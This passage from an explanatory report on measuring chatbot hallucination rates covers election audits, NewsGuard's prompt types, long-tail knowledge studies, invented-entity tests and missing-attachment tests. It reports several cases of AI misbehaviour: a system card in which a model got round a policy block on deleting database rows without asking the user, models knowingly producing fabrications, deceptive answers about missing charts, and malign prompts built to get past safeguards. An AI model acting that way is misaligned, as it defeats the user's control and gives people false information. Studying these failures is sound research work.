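Differences between the products tested explain part of the spread. The two companies that States United tested, OpenAI and Google, also had the two most accurate models in ISD's test. The definition of an error matters at least as much. In the Post's data, about 11% of all guides named a wrong district. The rate rises to 22% if only guides that named a district are counted, and to about 59% of all guides if naming no district also counts as an error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%, but 48% is the share of guides that named no district. Such an omission can leave a voter without help, but it isn't a hallucination. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity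 gave a wrong district least often, but they usually gave none.

Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of its errors and paused the Alexa assistant's ability to create voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems it learns about, Microsoft was looking into the results, and Google said its systems check claims about elections against trusted data. OpenAI's and Amazon's chatbots appeared to respond differently after the Post contacted the companies, so rerunning the same test would partly measure how companies respond to journalists.

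### The dispute over the developer interface

Companies offer their models both as chatbots and through an API, which lets other software send prompts directly to the model. An API makes it practical to collect thousands of answers, but the chatbot may add instructions, safeguards or sources that the API leaves out.

McQue (2026) reported the nonprofit's results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked internally and found Claude's API and web answers comparable. Microsoft said only that it had improved Copilot's answers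 about elections.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. It told the Post that a partnership with Democracy Works, a voting-information group, would bring official state information into conversations on Claude.ai, its own website, and a test through the API could miss that. ISD also used APIs for five of its six models, and names this as a limitation. But the objection doesn't show how many of the errors would disappear on the website. Sending the same questions to both versions on the same days would measure the difference. If the website's error rate were 23% instead of 33%, about 310 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

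Anthropic has also published its own test, with more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Searching makes outdated answers less likely, but a model can search and still get the answer wrong.

This argument had already come up in 2024, when researchers tested models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers to voters' questions inaccurate. According to the researchers' account in the Las Vegas Sun, Meta replied that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not something the public would use to ask about elections.

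OpenAI's complaint in the NPR story was about a different test, in which NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, some of which said that the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates for the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI called this an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That description is fair, but it doesn't apply to the 13.9%, which came from ordinary search questions.

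### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, combines neutral questions and deliberate provocation in one score. For each audit its analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online. As NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains, they put each claim to every chatbot in three ways:

- **Innocent:** a neutral question about the claim.
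- **Leading:** a question that assumes the claim is true and asks for details.
- **Malign:** a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

If the false claim were that a town's mayor had banned bicycles, an innocent prompt might ask whether the mayor had done so. A leading prompt would ask why the mayor banned them, which makes it a false-premise question. A malign prompt might request a news story announcing the ban. The three prompts differ in task as well as tone, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment on wording.

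Each chatbot receives 30 prompts, three versions for each of ten claims. Analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim without refuting it counts as misinformation, even if it advises caution. The headline rate is the share of all 30 answers classified as misinformation, so a chatbot can lower its rate by declining to answer.

NewsGuard's April 2026 audit of Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, includes rates for each kind of prompt. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* gives the French results, and Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* gives the English ones. Mistral did not answer NewsGuard's requests for comment.

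| Prompts | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | about 10% | 10% |
| Leading | about 60% | 70% |
| Malign | about 80% | 90% |
| **All 30** | **50%** | **56.7%** |

The French headline is 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 answers out of 30. It gives each kind of prompt a weight of one third because NewsGuard wrote equal numbers of each. With other weights, the same answers produce very different totals. Apart from the equal split, the mixes below are invented:

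| Innocent / leading / malign | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 50% | 56.7% |
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 26% | 29% |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Innocent only | 10% | 10% |

If nine in ten people who ask about such claims ask neutrally, the headline overstates their risk more than threefold. Nobody outside Mistral can say which row is closest to real use. The audit is also too small for reweighting to give a precise answer, because one failure in ten innocent prompts is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. In the 90/9/1 mix, that uncertainty alone would put the French total between about 7% and 47%.

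Even the rate for innocent prompts doesn't represent typical news use, because every prompt concerns a claim that NewsGuard already knew to be false and in circulation, and most questions about the news presumably don't.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers critics who say that leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. It calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some real users want their beliefs confirmed and some propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. This is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't justify giving them equal weight in an average, because it doesn't show that propagandists make up a third of users.

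The malign prompts measure failures to prevent misuse, which are often not hallucinations in the sense of falsehoods that the model presents to its user as fact. A propagandist who requests a false news story and gets one has not been misled, unlike a user who believes a false answer to a neutral question. Of the three rates, the innocent one is the most relevant to an ordinary reader, and the malign one to someone worried about propaganda. The average is hard to use for either purpose.

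NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to companies making their chatbots decline fewer prompts and letting them search the web, where they could find the false claims. Both changes also made the chatbots more useful for other questions, so they could score worse on this audit while making fewer errors elsewhere.

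NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. A different choice of ten claims could account for the whole fall from 35%. Ten chatbots with 30 prompts each give 300 answers, but all of them concern the same ten claims. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 would carry about as much information as 44 independent answers, and the margin of error would be around 14 points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) uses the same design.

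ISD's test included prompts much like NewsGuard's leading ones but found far lower rates. On five leading or biased questions per state about election controversies, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time. A language model graded the answers, and a check of 5% of its decisions put its accuracy at 92% to 100%, so grading errors could be as large as the measured rate. But even 10% would be far below the 60% and 70% for Le Chat. The two tests covered different models and different kinds of claims. ISD used recurring stories, such as those about voting machines, that fact-checkers have refuted for years, while NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading. NewsGuard says that later replications can come out differently because chatbots start to cite new debunks. The age of a claim may therefore matter as much as the way a user asks about it.

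### What audits add and what they lack

Audits can catch errors about current events that a fixed benchmark would miss. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing its data. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, searched the chatbot answers it had been collecting since July and found 869 that quoted the firm's figures, covering 15 of the 63 races. Most of these answers cited websites that compile polls. The 869 are only 0.6% of all the answers collected, but many of the others concerned subjects such as voting rules, where no poll would appear. Of 122 answers about the Georgia races, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey.

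Outside auditors have no stake in making a particular model look good, and can publish results that a company would prefer to keep private. But they have interests of their own. The EBU's members, for example, compete with chatbots for audiences, and their report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. Such interests are a reason to look for audits with published questions and answers, which let others check the grading. ISD offers its full dataset to researchers on request. When the company Forum AI published a study of chatbots' news answers in May 2026, Anthropic responded by asking for the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

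Auditors can't see how often people ask the questions in their tests, though companies occasionally publish usage figures. *Elections and AI in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) puts election-related activity at under 0.5% of Claude's use that year, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. If 1% of prompts were questions about voting and a third of the answers were wrong, those errors would add only about 0.3 percentage points to Claude's overall error rate.

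In response to NPR, Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week of September 2026. The candidate lists are therefore rare per conversation, but at that rate ten million conversations would include about 1,000 such requests. The figure doesn't cover questions about deadlines or registration, so it can't be used to estimate how many voters received wrong information about voting logistics.

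### Counts of incidents

Some collections record only failures. For example, people track court filings in which lawyers cited cases that a chatbot invented. Each confirmed filing shows that a hallucination got past a lawyer and into court. The count cannot be converted into a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

The number of known filings with invented citations depends on how many documents lawyers write with AI, how often the model invents a citation, how often the lawyer misses it, and how often a judge or opponent notices. Suppose a tracker lists 100 bad filings. If lawyers had used AI for 10,000 filings and courts had caught half of the bad ones, 2% of those filings would contain an invented citation. If lawyers had used it for a million and courts had caught a tenth, the rate would be 0.1%. The count could also rise while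 the model improved, if lawyers used it more or if judges and opponents checked citations more carefully.

In general incident databases, one entry can also stand for almost anything. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logs NewsGuard's entire 2025 audit as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary gives the rise from 18% to 35% but omits that every prompt concerned a known falsehood.

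A court could estimate a hallucination rate by checking the citations in a random sample of all its filings, including those that nobody had complained about, and asking the lawyers which filings they had prepared with AI.

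## Well-known and little-known topics

Question sets differ greatly in how obscure their subjects are. A model that gives Einstein's birthplace correctly may invent one for a minor footballer. Researchers call the footballer a long-tail topic, one that few texts mention and few people ask about. The name comes from charts that rank topics by popularity, where a few very popular topics are followed by a long tail of obscure ones.

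### The same question about different subjects

To measure the effect of popularity, a tester has to change the subject and keep the question the same. Otherwise, questions about obscure people might also ask for harder kinds of fact. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, did this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from 16 templates, such as one asking which city a person was born in. They filled the templates with random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

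GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, GPT-Neo 6B, did nearly as well on those 4,000, with 15%. Larger models had mainly learned more about popular subjects. The effect of popularity also varied between templates, and it was small for questions about which country something is in, probably because a model can often guess the country from the name.

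Accuracy alone doesn't give a hallucination rate, because a model can fail to answer correctly by abstaining. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated wrong answers from abstentions by telling models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. They ranked subjects by popularity and divided the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, ranked by votes on IMDb, the head contains 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. They used each of their 423 question templates equally often for the head, torso and tail, producing 18,171 questions in all.

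| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B: correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B: unsure or no answer | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both less accurate on obscure subjects, but GPT-4's hallucination rate fell as subjects became more obscure, while Llama 2's rose. GPT-4 abstained much more often on obscure subjects, whereas Llama 2's abstention rate hardly changed. Among the questions GPT-4 attempted, the share of wrong answers rose from 37% for the best-known subjects to 46% for the most obscure. A test full of obscure questions therefore produces lower accuracy, but not always a higher hallucination rate.

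The decline is steeper in long answers. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT write biographies of 183 people, Wikipedia supported 80% of its claims about the people who appear most often in training text and 16% of its claims about the rarest. Perplexity's chatbot searched the web, but its accuracy still fell by about half for rare people. Claims late in a biography were also less accurate than early ones. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which other texts mention often, and then move on to details that few texts contain.

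### Counting documents

Page views measure how many people read about a topic, not how often it appears in the text a model learns from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data directly. For thousands of existing quiz and search questions, they used software that recognises names in text to count the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents contained the pair, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

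These questions didn't share a template, so the obscure ones might have been harder for anyone. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. They found that people who had answered the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The second model also trained on about 30% less text, which made it slightly worse in general, but the experiment is still good evidence that the model's knowledge came from the deleted documents.

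Search weakens this dependence, because the model can read the fact instead of remembering it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, accuracy rose most on the rarest questions. In Mallen and colleagues' test, a retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but made 10% wrong that had been right, mostly when the paragraph did not contain the answer.

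### Where measures of popularity disagree

Developers of the leading models keep their training data private, so outsiders usually can't count the training documents on a topic. Public collections are a reasonable substitute, since Kandpal and colleagues found that document counts from five of them put questions in much the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Page views are even easier to get. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that each of 22 models assigned to the subject's name, a sign of how familiar the name was from training. The correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views are a better substitute for some models than for others.

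Another common measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between this number and how often models answered correctly. On the 78 questions with English page-view data, page views had a correlation of 0.77, and the number of editions added no predictive power. An article in forty languages may still have few readers, and English-language discussion probably makes up more of the training text.

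All these measures describe the subject of a question, but accuracy also depends on which fact about the subject is requested. For the most prominent subjects in Li's set, models answered 73% of questions correctly when the answer was a name and 47% when it was a founding year. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts repeat the name of a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom give its opening date. Models also did better on the founding years of academic journals, and worse on those of towns, than the number of language editions would predict. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when very few documents contained both the subject and the answer, the number that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. A question about a famous city can therefore count as little-known if few documents contain the answer.

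*KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, combines page views, links, connections in a database and page length into one score. It then adjusts the score for each type of subject according to how well models answered questions about that type. The adjusted score may predict difficulty better, but because it is based partly on models' results, it can't provide independent evidence that popularity affects those results.

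### Current models

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked three models for all the facts they knew about 600 subjects from Wikipedia, without web search. They used the number of Wikidata entries about each subject as the measure of popularity and checked a sample of 1,000 claims per model in each band:

| Wikidata entries | Share of subjects | GPT-5.4: claims without support | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
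|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 62% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 48.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 25.5% | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 20.8% | 37.0% | 45.8% |

These differences are far smaller than the one Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT, partly because the prompt included an instruction to list fewer facts about less popular subjects and none about unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.4 had less knowledge of obscure subjects, recovering 39% of the reference facts in the most popular band and 24% in the least popular. Its error rate stayed fairly steady partly because it listed fewer facts about those subjects. The sample also leaves out the most obscure subjects, because every subject needed at least ten Wikidata entries and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

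The percentages in the table overstate the errors because an unsupported claim can still be true. In the study's main test, sources contradicted only 6.7% of GPT-5.4's claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 8.9%.

Accuracy still falls steeply for little-known topics when the questions are fixed, which leaves a model less room to choose what it says. Li asked models to name a computer scientist's research area and a paper, system, institution or colleague connected with that scientist. The average score across 140 models was 59% for researchers with at least 10,000 citations and 7% for those with fewer than 100. Many of these models are small, so the best models would score higher in both groups.

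Li also sorted 1,400 questions into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six reference models could answer them. The hardest level contains the questions that even the strongest reference model got wrong, which partly explains why the best models answered only 22% to 28% of them correctly without search. GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model in that test, so later models may do better.

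Models differ greatly in how often they abstain when they don't know the answer. On the three hardest levels, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer to about 98% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and abstained on the rest. For the smallest GPT-5 models the figure was 3% to 4%, and Claude models averaged 11%. Two models that know equally little about obscure subjects can therefore have hallucination rates near opposite ends of the scale.

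*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of small open models as they gave confident wrong answers. In one of them, Mistral-7B, the right answer typically ranked sixth among the possible next words on a quiz about well-known subjects, and 42nd on PopQA. This suggests that errors about well-known subjects are often near misses, while for little-known ones the model may hardly have learned the fact.

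None of these 2026 tests let models search. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test of gpt-5-thinking on biographies, where web access removed most errors. But OpenAI reported only averages over everyone in the set, which don't show how much error rates still differ between famous and obscure people.

### A researcher grades his own biography

Checking claims about obscure people is difficult because few sources mention them. For *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by sending the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to 33 models through their APIs and marking the errors himself. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other 20 made from one error to ten or more. They named the wrong doctoral supervisor and credited him with prizes he hadn't won and software he hadn't written.

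Some newer models made more errors than older ones. GPT-5.1 made two errors while GPT-5 made none, and Gemini 3 Pro made four while two older Gemini models made none. Each model gave only one answer, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Length also matters, since the longest answer, which had at least ten errors, was eight times as long as the shortest, which had none.

Monperrus argues that he represents average people better than a celebrity would. But he is still much better documented than most people, with publications and university web pages, and he knows of nobody else with his name. Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unusual names. A model would probably write a worse biography of a private person who shares a name with several others, or none if the model is cautious.

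### Why facts seen once predict errors

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect errors on obscure facts. Their argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants. It has four steps:

1. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.
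2. The training text omits many such facts, and there is a way to estimate how many. In Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the share of observations that occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements will concern people who haven't appeared at all.
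3. A base model imitates its training text. If that text usually answers such questions with a date, the model will also give dates for people it has never seen.
4. Nearly all of those dates will be wrong, so the model's error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%.

The facts seen once are only a gauge. A model may remember every one of them, and the unavoidable errors come from facts it never saw. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

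$$\text{error rate} \ge S - \delta - \frac{2}{M} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$, the singleton rate, is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once. Examples that say "I don't know" count towards $N$ but not as singletons, so a larger share of them lowers the floor. $M$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the prompts, 364 for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training text and the model's output contain answers to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold, which is 1 in 364 for birthdays.

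With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and a $\delta$ of zero, the floor is about 18%. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so for large collections the floor is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

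The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact is random, unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way. Errors in the text would probably raise the real rate, while patterns that help a model guess, such as a name that suggests a country, would lower it. The proof also assumes the test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. The rate can therefore be well below the floor on a test that asks only about people as famous as Einstein, and much higher if the test asks only about people with a single obituary.

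A model can hallucinate less often than the floor by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it no longer imitates its training text, so $\delta$ is large and the formula gives no useful lower limit. Training after the base stage can also increase $\delta$. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before that training and less so afterwards.

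A model with search can also look up facts that were missing from its training. This fails when no page has the fact or the search misses it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess in that case.

### Choosing topics for a test

Picking encyclopedia articles at random mostly yields subjects that few people ask about. In Giordano and Razniewski's sample of Wikipedia, 62% of subjects fell in the least popular band and only 5% in the most popular. Choosing subjects in proportion to their page views brings the test closer to what the public reads, but leaves few questions about obscure subjects.

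On Sun and colleagues' questions about films and the people who make them, Llama 2's hallucination rate depends on how subjects are weighted. If every subject counts equally, nearly all the weight falls on the least popular of three bands, and the rate is about 45%. If subjects count in proportion to their popularity, each band gets a third of the weight, and the rate is 34%. GPT-4's rate is about 15% either way because it often abstained on obscure films, but its accuracy is 42% with popularity weights and about 11% without them.

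An average weighted by page views can also hide very poor results in the tail, and so badly mislead someone who uses a model for local history. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise concludes that current evaluation practices obscure how models behave in the tail.

Page views may also understate how often people ask chatbots about obscure things. People ask about their employer, their street or a part for an old boiler, and most of these have no Wikipedia page. About half of the distinct names that Zhao, Goyal and colleagues took from WildChat had no Wikipedia page among their sources. Users can also ask about obscure details of famous subjects, and these questions would be classed as popular based on page views.

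Chatbot users probably ask about little-known subjects more than page views suggest, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more. Mallen and colleagues found some evidence against this: popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches. But the benchmark includes only searches for which Google returned a Wikipedia page near the top, which excludes many searches about little-known subjects. A company could measure the difference by grouping a random sample of its users' questions by how popular their subjects are, and publish the share in each group.

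Until companies do this, testers should report a separate result for each popularity band instead of one average. Readers could then use the result for the band closest to their own questions, or weight the bands by their estimated mix of questions. Each band should use the same templates and give separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because GPT-4 and Llama 2 abstained at very different rates. This would take a moderate amount of testing. With 400 independent questions in each of five bands, a 20% hallucination rate in any band would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

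## Questions about things that do not exist and questions with false premises

Some question sets ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented printer, so a tester has no right answer to look up as there would be for an obscure subject. Others assume something false. A model can answer either kind of question well only by noticing what is wrong with it. These sets can produce very high hallucination rates, and people disagree about how relevant those rates are to ordinary use.

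### How testers invent a subject

Testers usually invent plausible people, places, products or works by recombining real names or by having a language model write new ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses both methods. One of its tests, NonExistentRefusal, consists entirely of questions about invented things.

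For animals, plants and bacteria, the researchers took scientific names from a database of over 145,000 taxonomic records. For medicines, they used a list of about 250,000 drugs. They swapped words between real names to make new ones, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked that each new name was not already in the source list. They made 2,000 names of each kind, or 8,000 in all.

Bang and colleagues also had language models invent businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Models often recognise that names they have made up are not real, so a model that wrote the questions would have an advantage in answering them. To reduce this advantage, they had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles among the three. They confirmed with a web search that each name was unused and ended up with 1,950 names.

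Neither check can prove that something does not exist. Biologists have described around two million species, far more than that database holds, and a small shop may have no web page. Random swaps will rarely produce the name of a real species, so this probably affects few questions. Invented business names are less reliable because someone may later open a shop with the same name. Testers who reuse such a set should repeat the search.

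Answers about invented things are easier to score than answers about real ones, because any specific description of an invented printer, for example, has no basis. HalluLens counts statements as hallucinations when they are inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, rather than when they are false, but this makes no difference for invented things. The grader only has to decide whether an answer treats the thing as real. The grader agreed with people about 95% of the time, far more often than OpenAI's fact-checking grader for GPT-5 did.

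The scoring rule is strict, though, and counts a brief, hedged answer the same as a page of invented detail if both accept that the thing exists. A Claude model described an invented plant, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as a flowering species from Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. According to Bang and colleagues, Claude models often hedged like this while still accepting that the thing existed. The rate therefore measures how often a model treats invented things as real, not how much it makes up about them.

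### Results, and the need for real things as controls

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows six of them. The last two columns come from other parts of HalluLens that use questions about real subjects with Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted model-written names | Declined short questions on real subjects | Declined long questions on real subjects |
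|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% | 63.6% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than model-written ones. The paper's discussion states the opposite, but its results are clear. One likely reason is that nearly every two-part Latin name in a model's training data belongs to a real species, so treating a new one as real is usually correct. The name also contains clues that a model can use in its answer. For example, *lusitanica* means "from Portugal", so a model can guess where the creature lives.

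The overall rate depends on how testers combine the two kinds of name. HalluLens gives each kind equal weight, which gives GPT-4o a rate of 42%. Weighting every question equally would give 57%, because recombined names outnumber the other kind four to one and GPT-4o has a higher rate on them.

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on NonExistentRefusal, so the results mean little without a matching test on real things. The Gemma models refused to discuss both invented and real medicines. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names but also declined 83% of short questions about real subjects. Claude 3 Haiku declined most of the short questions about real subjects, yet accepted 69% of the invented species and medicines.

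One way to combine the two results is to subtract the share of real questions a model declined from the share of invented things it rejected. A model that can't tell real things from invented ones scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. With the short questions as the control, GPT-4o scores 54 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 36. With the long questions, GPT-4o scores 58 and Llama scores 84. The ranking reverses because the controls differ in difficulty. The short questions ask for a single fact and cover obscure subjects, where a model may be right to decline, while the long ones leave out the most obscure subjects.

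Neither set is an ideal control, because neither matches the invented questions in form. A better control would be questions about real but obscure species from the same database, worded the same way. If a model accepted 66% of invented species and 70% of real obscure ones, it would be judging mostly by whether the name looked Latin. Comparing invented species with lions and oak trees would hide this, because any model can tell those apart.

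Controls also show what a developer gives up to improve the score. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, the average rate of accepting invented things rose from 24% to 41%. But the newer model declined 20% of short questions about real subjects, down from 52%, and answered 40% correctly, up from 30%. Most users would probably prefer the newer model despite its much worse score on NonExistentRefusal.

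### Recognising a name from the inside

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how it distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. They found a group of features (patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea) that lead the model to say it lacks the information to answer. These features are active by default, so the model declines when asked about an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin. When a question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the default ones and the model answers.

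The researchers then switched on the features for known entities while asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model answered chess. This is good evidence that these features help cause invented answers.

The signal can also be wrong even when no one alters it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. They think the name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, even though it didn't know the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). By changing the strength of these signals, they could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent details about people it didn't.

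Another reason recombined names fool models so often may be that each half is real and possibly familiar. Testers could check this guess by comparing swaps of common words with swaps of rare ones.

More recent evidence suggests that some inventions aren't failures of recognition, because the model has the information it needs to abstain and answers anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. One recurring pattern was that the model's internal activity represented invented facts as fabrications while the model was producing them.

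But the internal signal can also be wrong. In one transcript, Opus 5 was stopped by a policy block from deleting rows in a database table and used a workaround without asking the user. Just before it acted, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model wrongly believed the user had already approved. These transcripts were all selected because they were unusual, so they can't show how often either pattern occurs.

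### Missing images, tools and attachments

A question can also refer to something missing from the conversation. OpenAI tests this by giving models chart questions from a set called CharXiv without the images. A model that reads a number off a missing chart is hallucinating, and its answer is also deceptive in OpenAI's sense. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that o3 gave deceptive answers to 87% of these questions and gpt-5-thinking to 9%. When the web browser was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%.

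OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on much the same situations. It removed important content from requests, disabled tools and set impossible coding tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The fall from 87% to 9% is therefore strong evidence that this training works on the cases it covers, but weaker evidence that it works on other unanswerable questions. GPT-5.2's failures on missing images under a strict output format also show that the improvement didn't last in every setting.

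Anthropic measures something similar with two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the other, the prompt mentions an attachment that isn't there, a conversation that never happened or a template slot that nobody filled in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the share of honest responses, from which these hallucination rates follow:

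| Model | Made up a tool's output | Made up missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |

With 500 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about two to three points. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on tools could easily be chance, but the gap on missing material is too large to be chance. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. The same tendency helped it on factual tests, where it answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.8.

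Anthropic built the missing-tools set by keeping prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, hallucinated. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic card, gives Opus 4.6 a non-hallucination rate of 26.0%, so it made up output for 74% of the prompts, far more than the newer models did. The 74% mainly reflects how the prompts were selected. The newer models' rates are more informative, though they too come from prompts chosen for their difficulty.

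Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. That result comes from an automated audit in which another model conducts simulated conversations, not from the two sets of 500 prompts.

Missing attachments are probably much more common in everyday use than questions about invented species. People forget to upload files or paste unfilled templates, and uploads fail. A company could easily measure how often attachments are missing, since its software can detect whether a file arrived.

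### Three kinds of false premise

The difficulty of a false-premise question depends on what the model has to know to notice the mistake.
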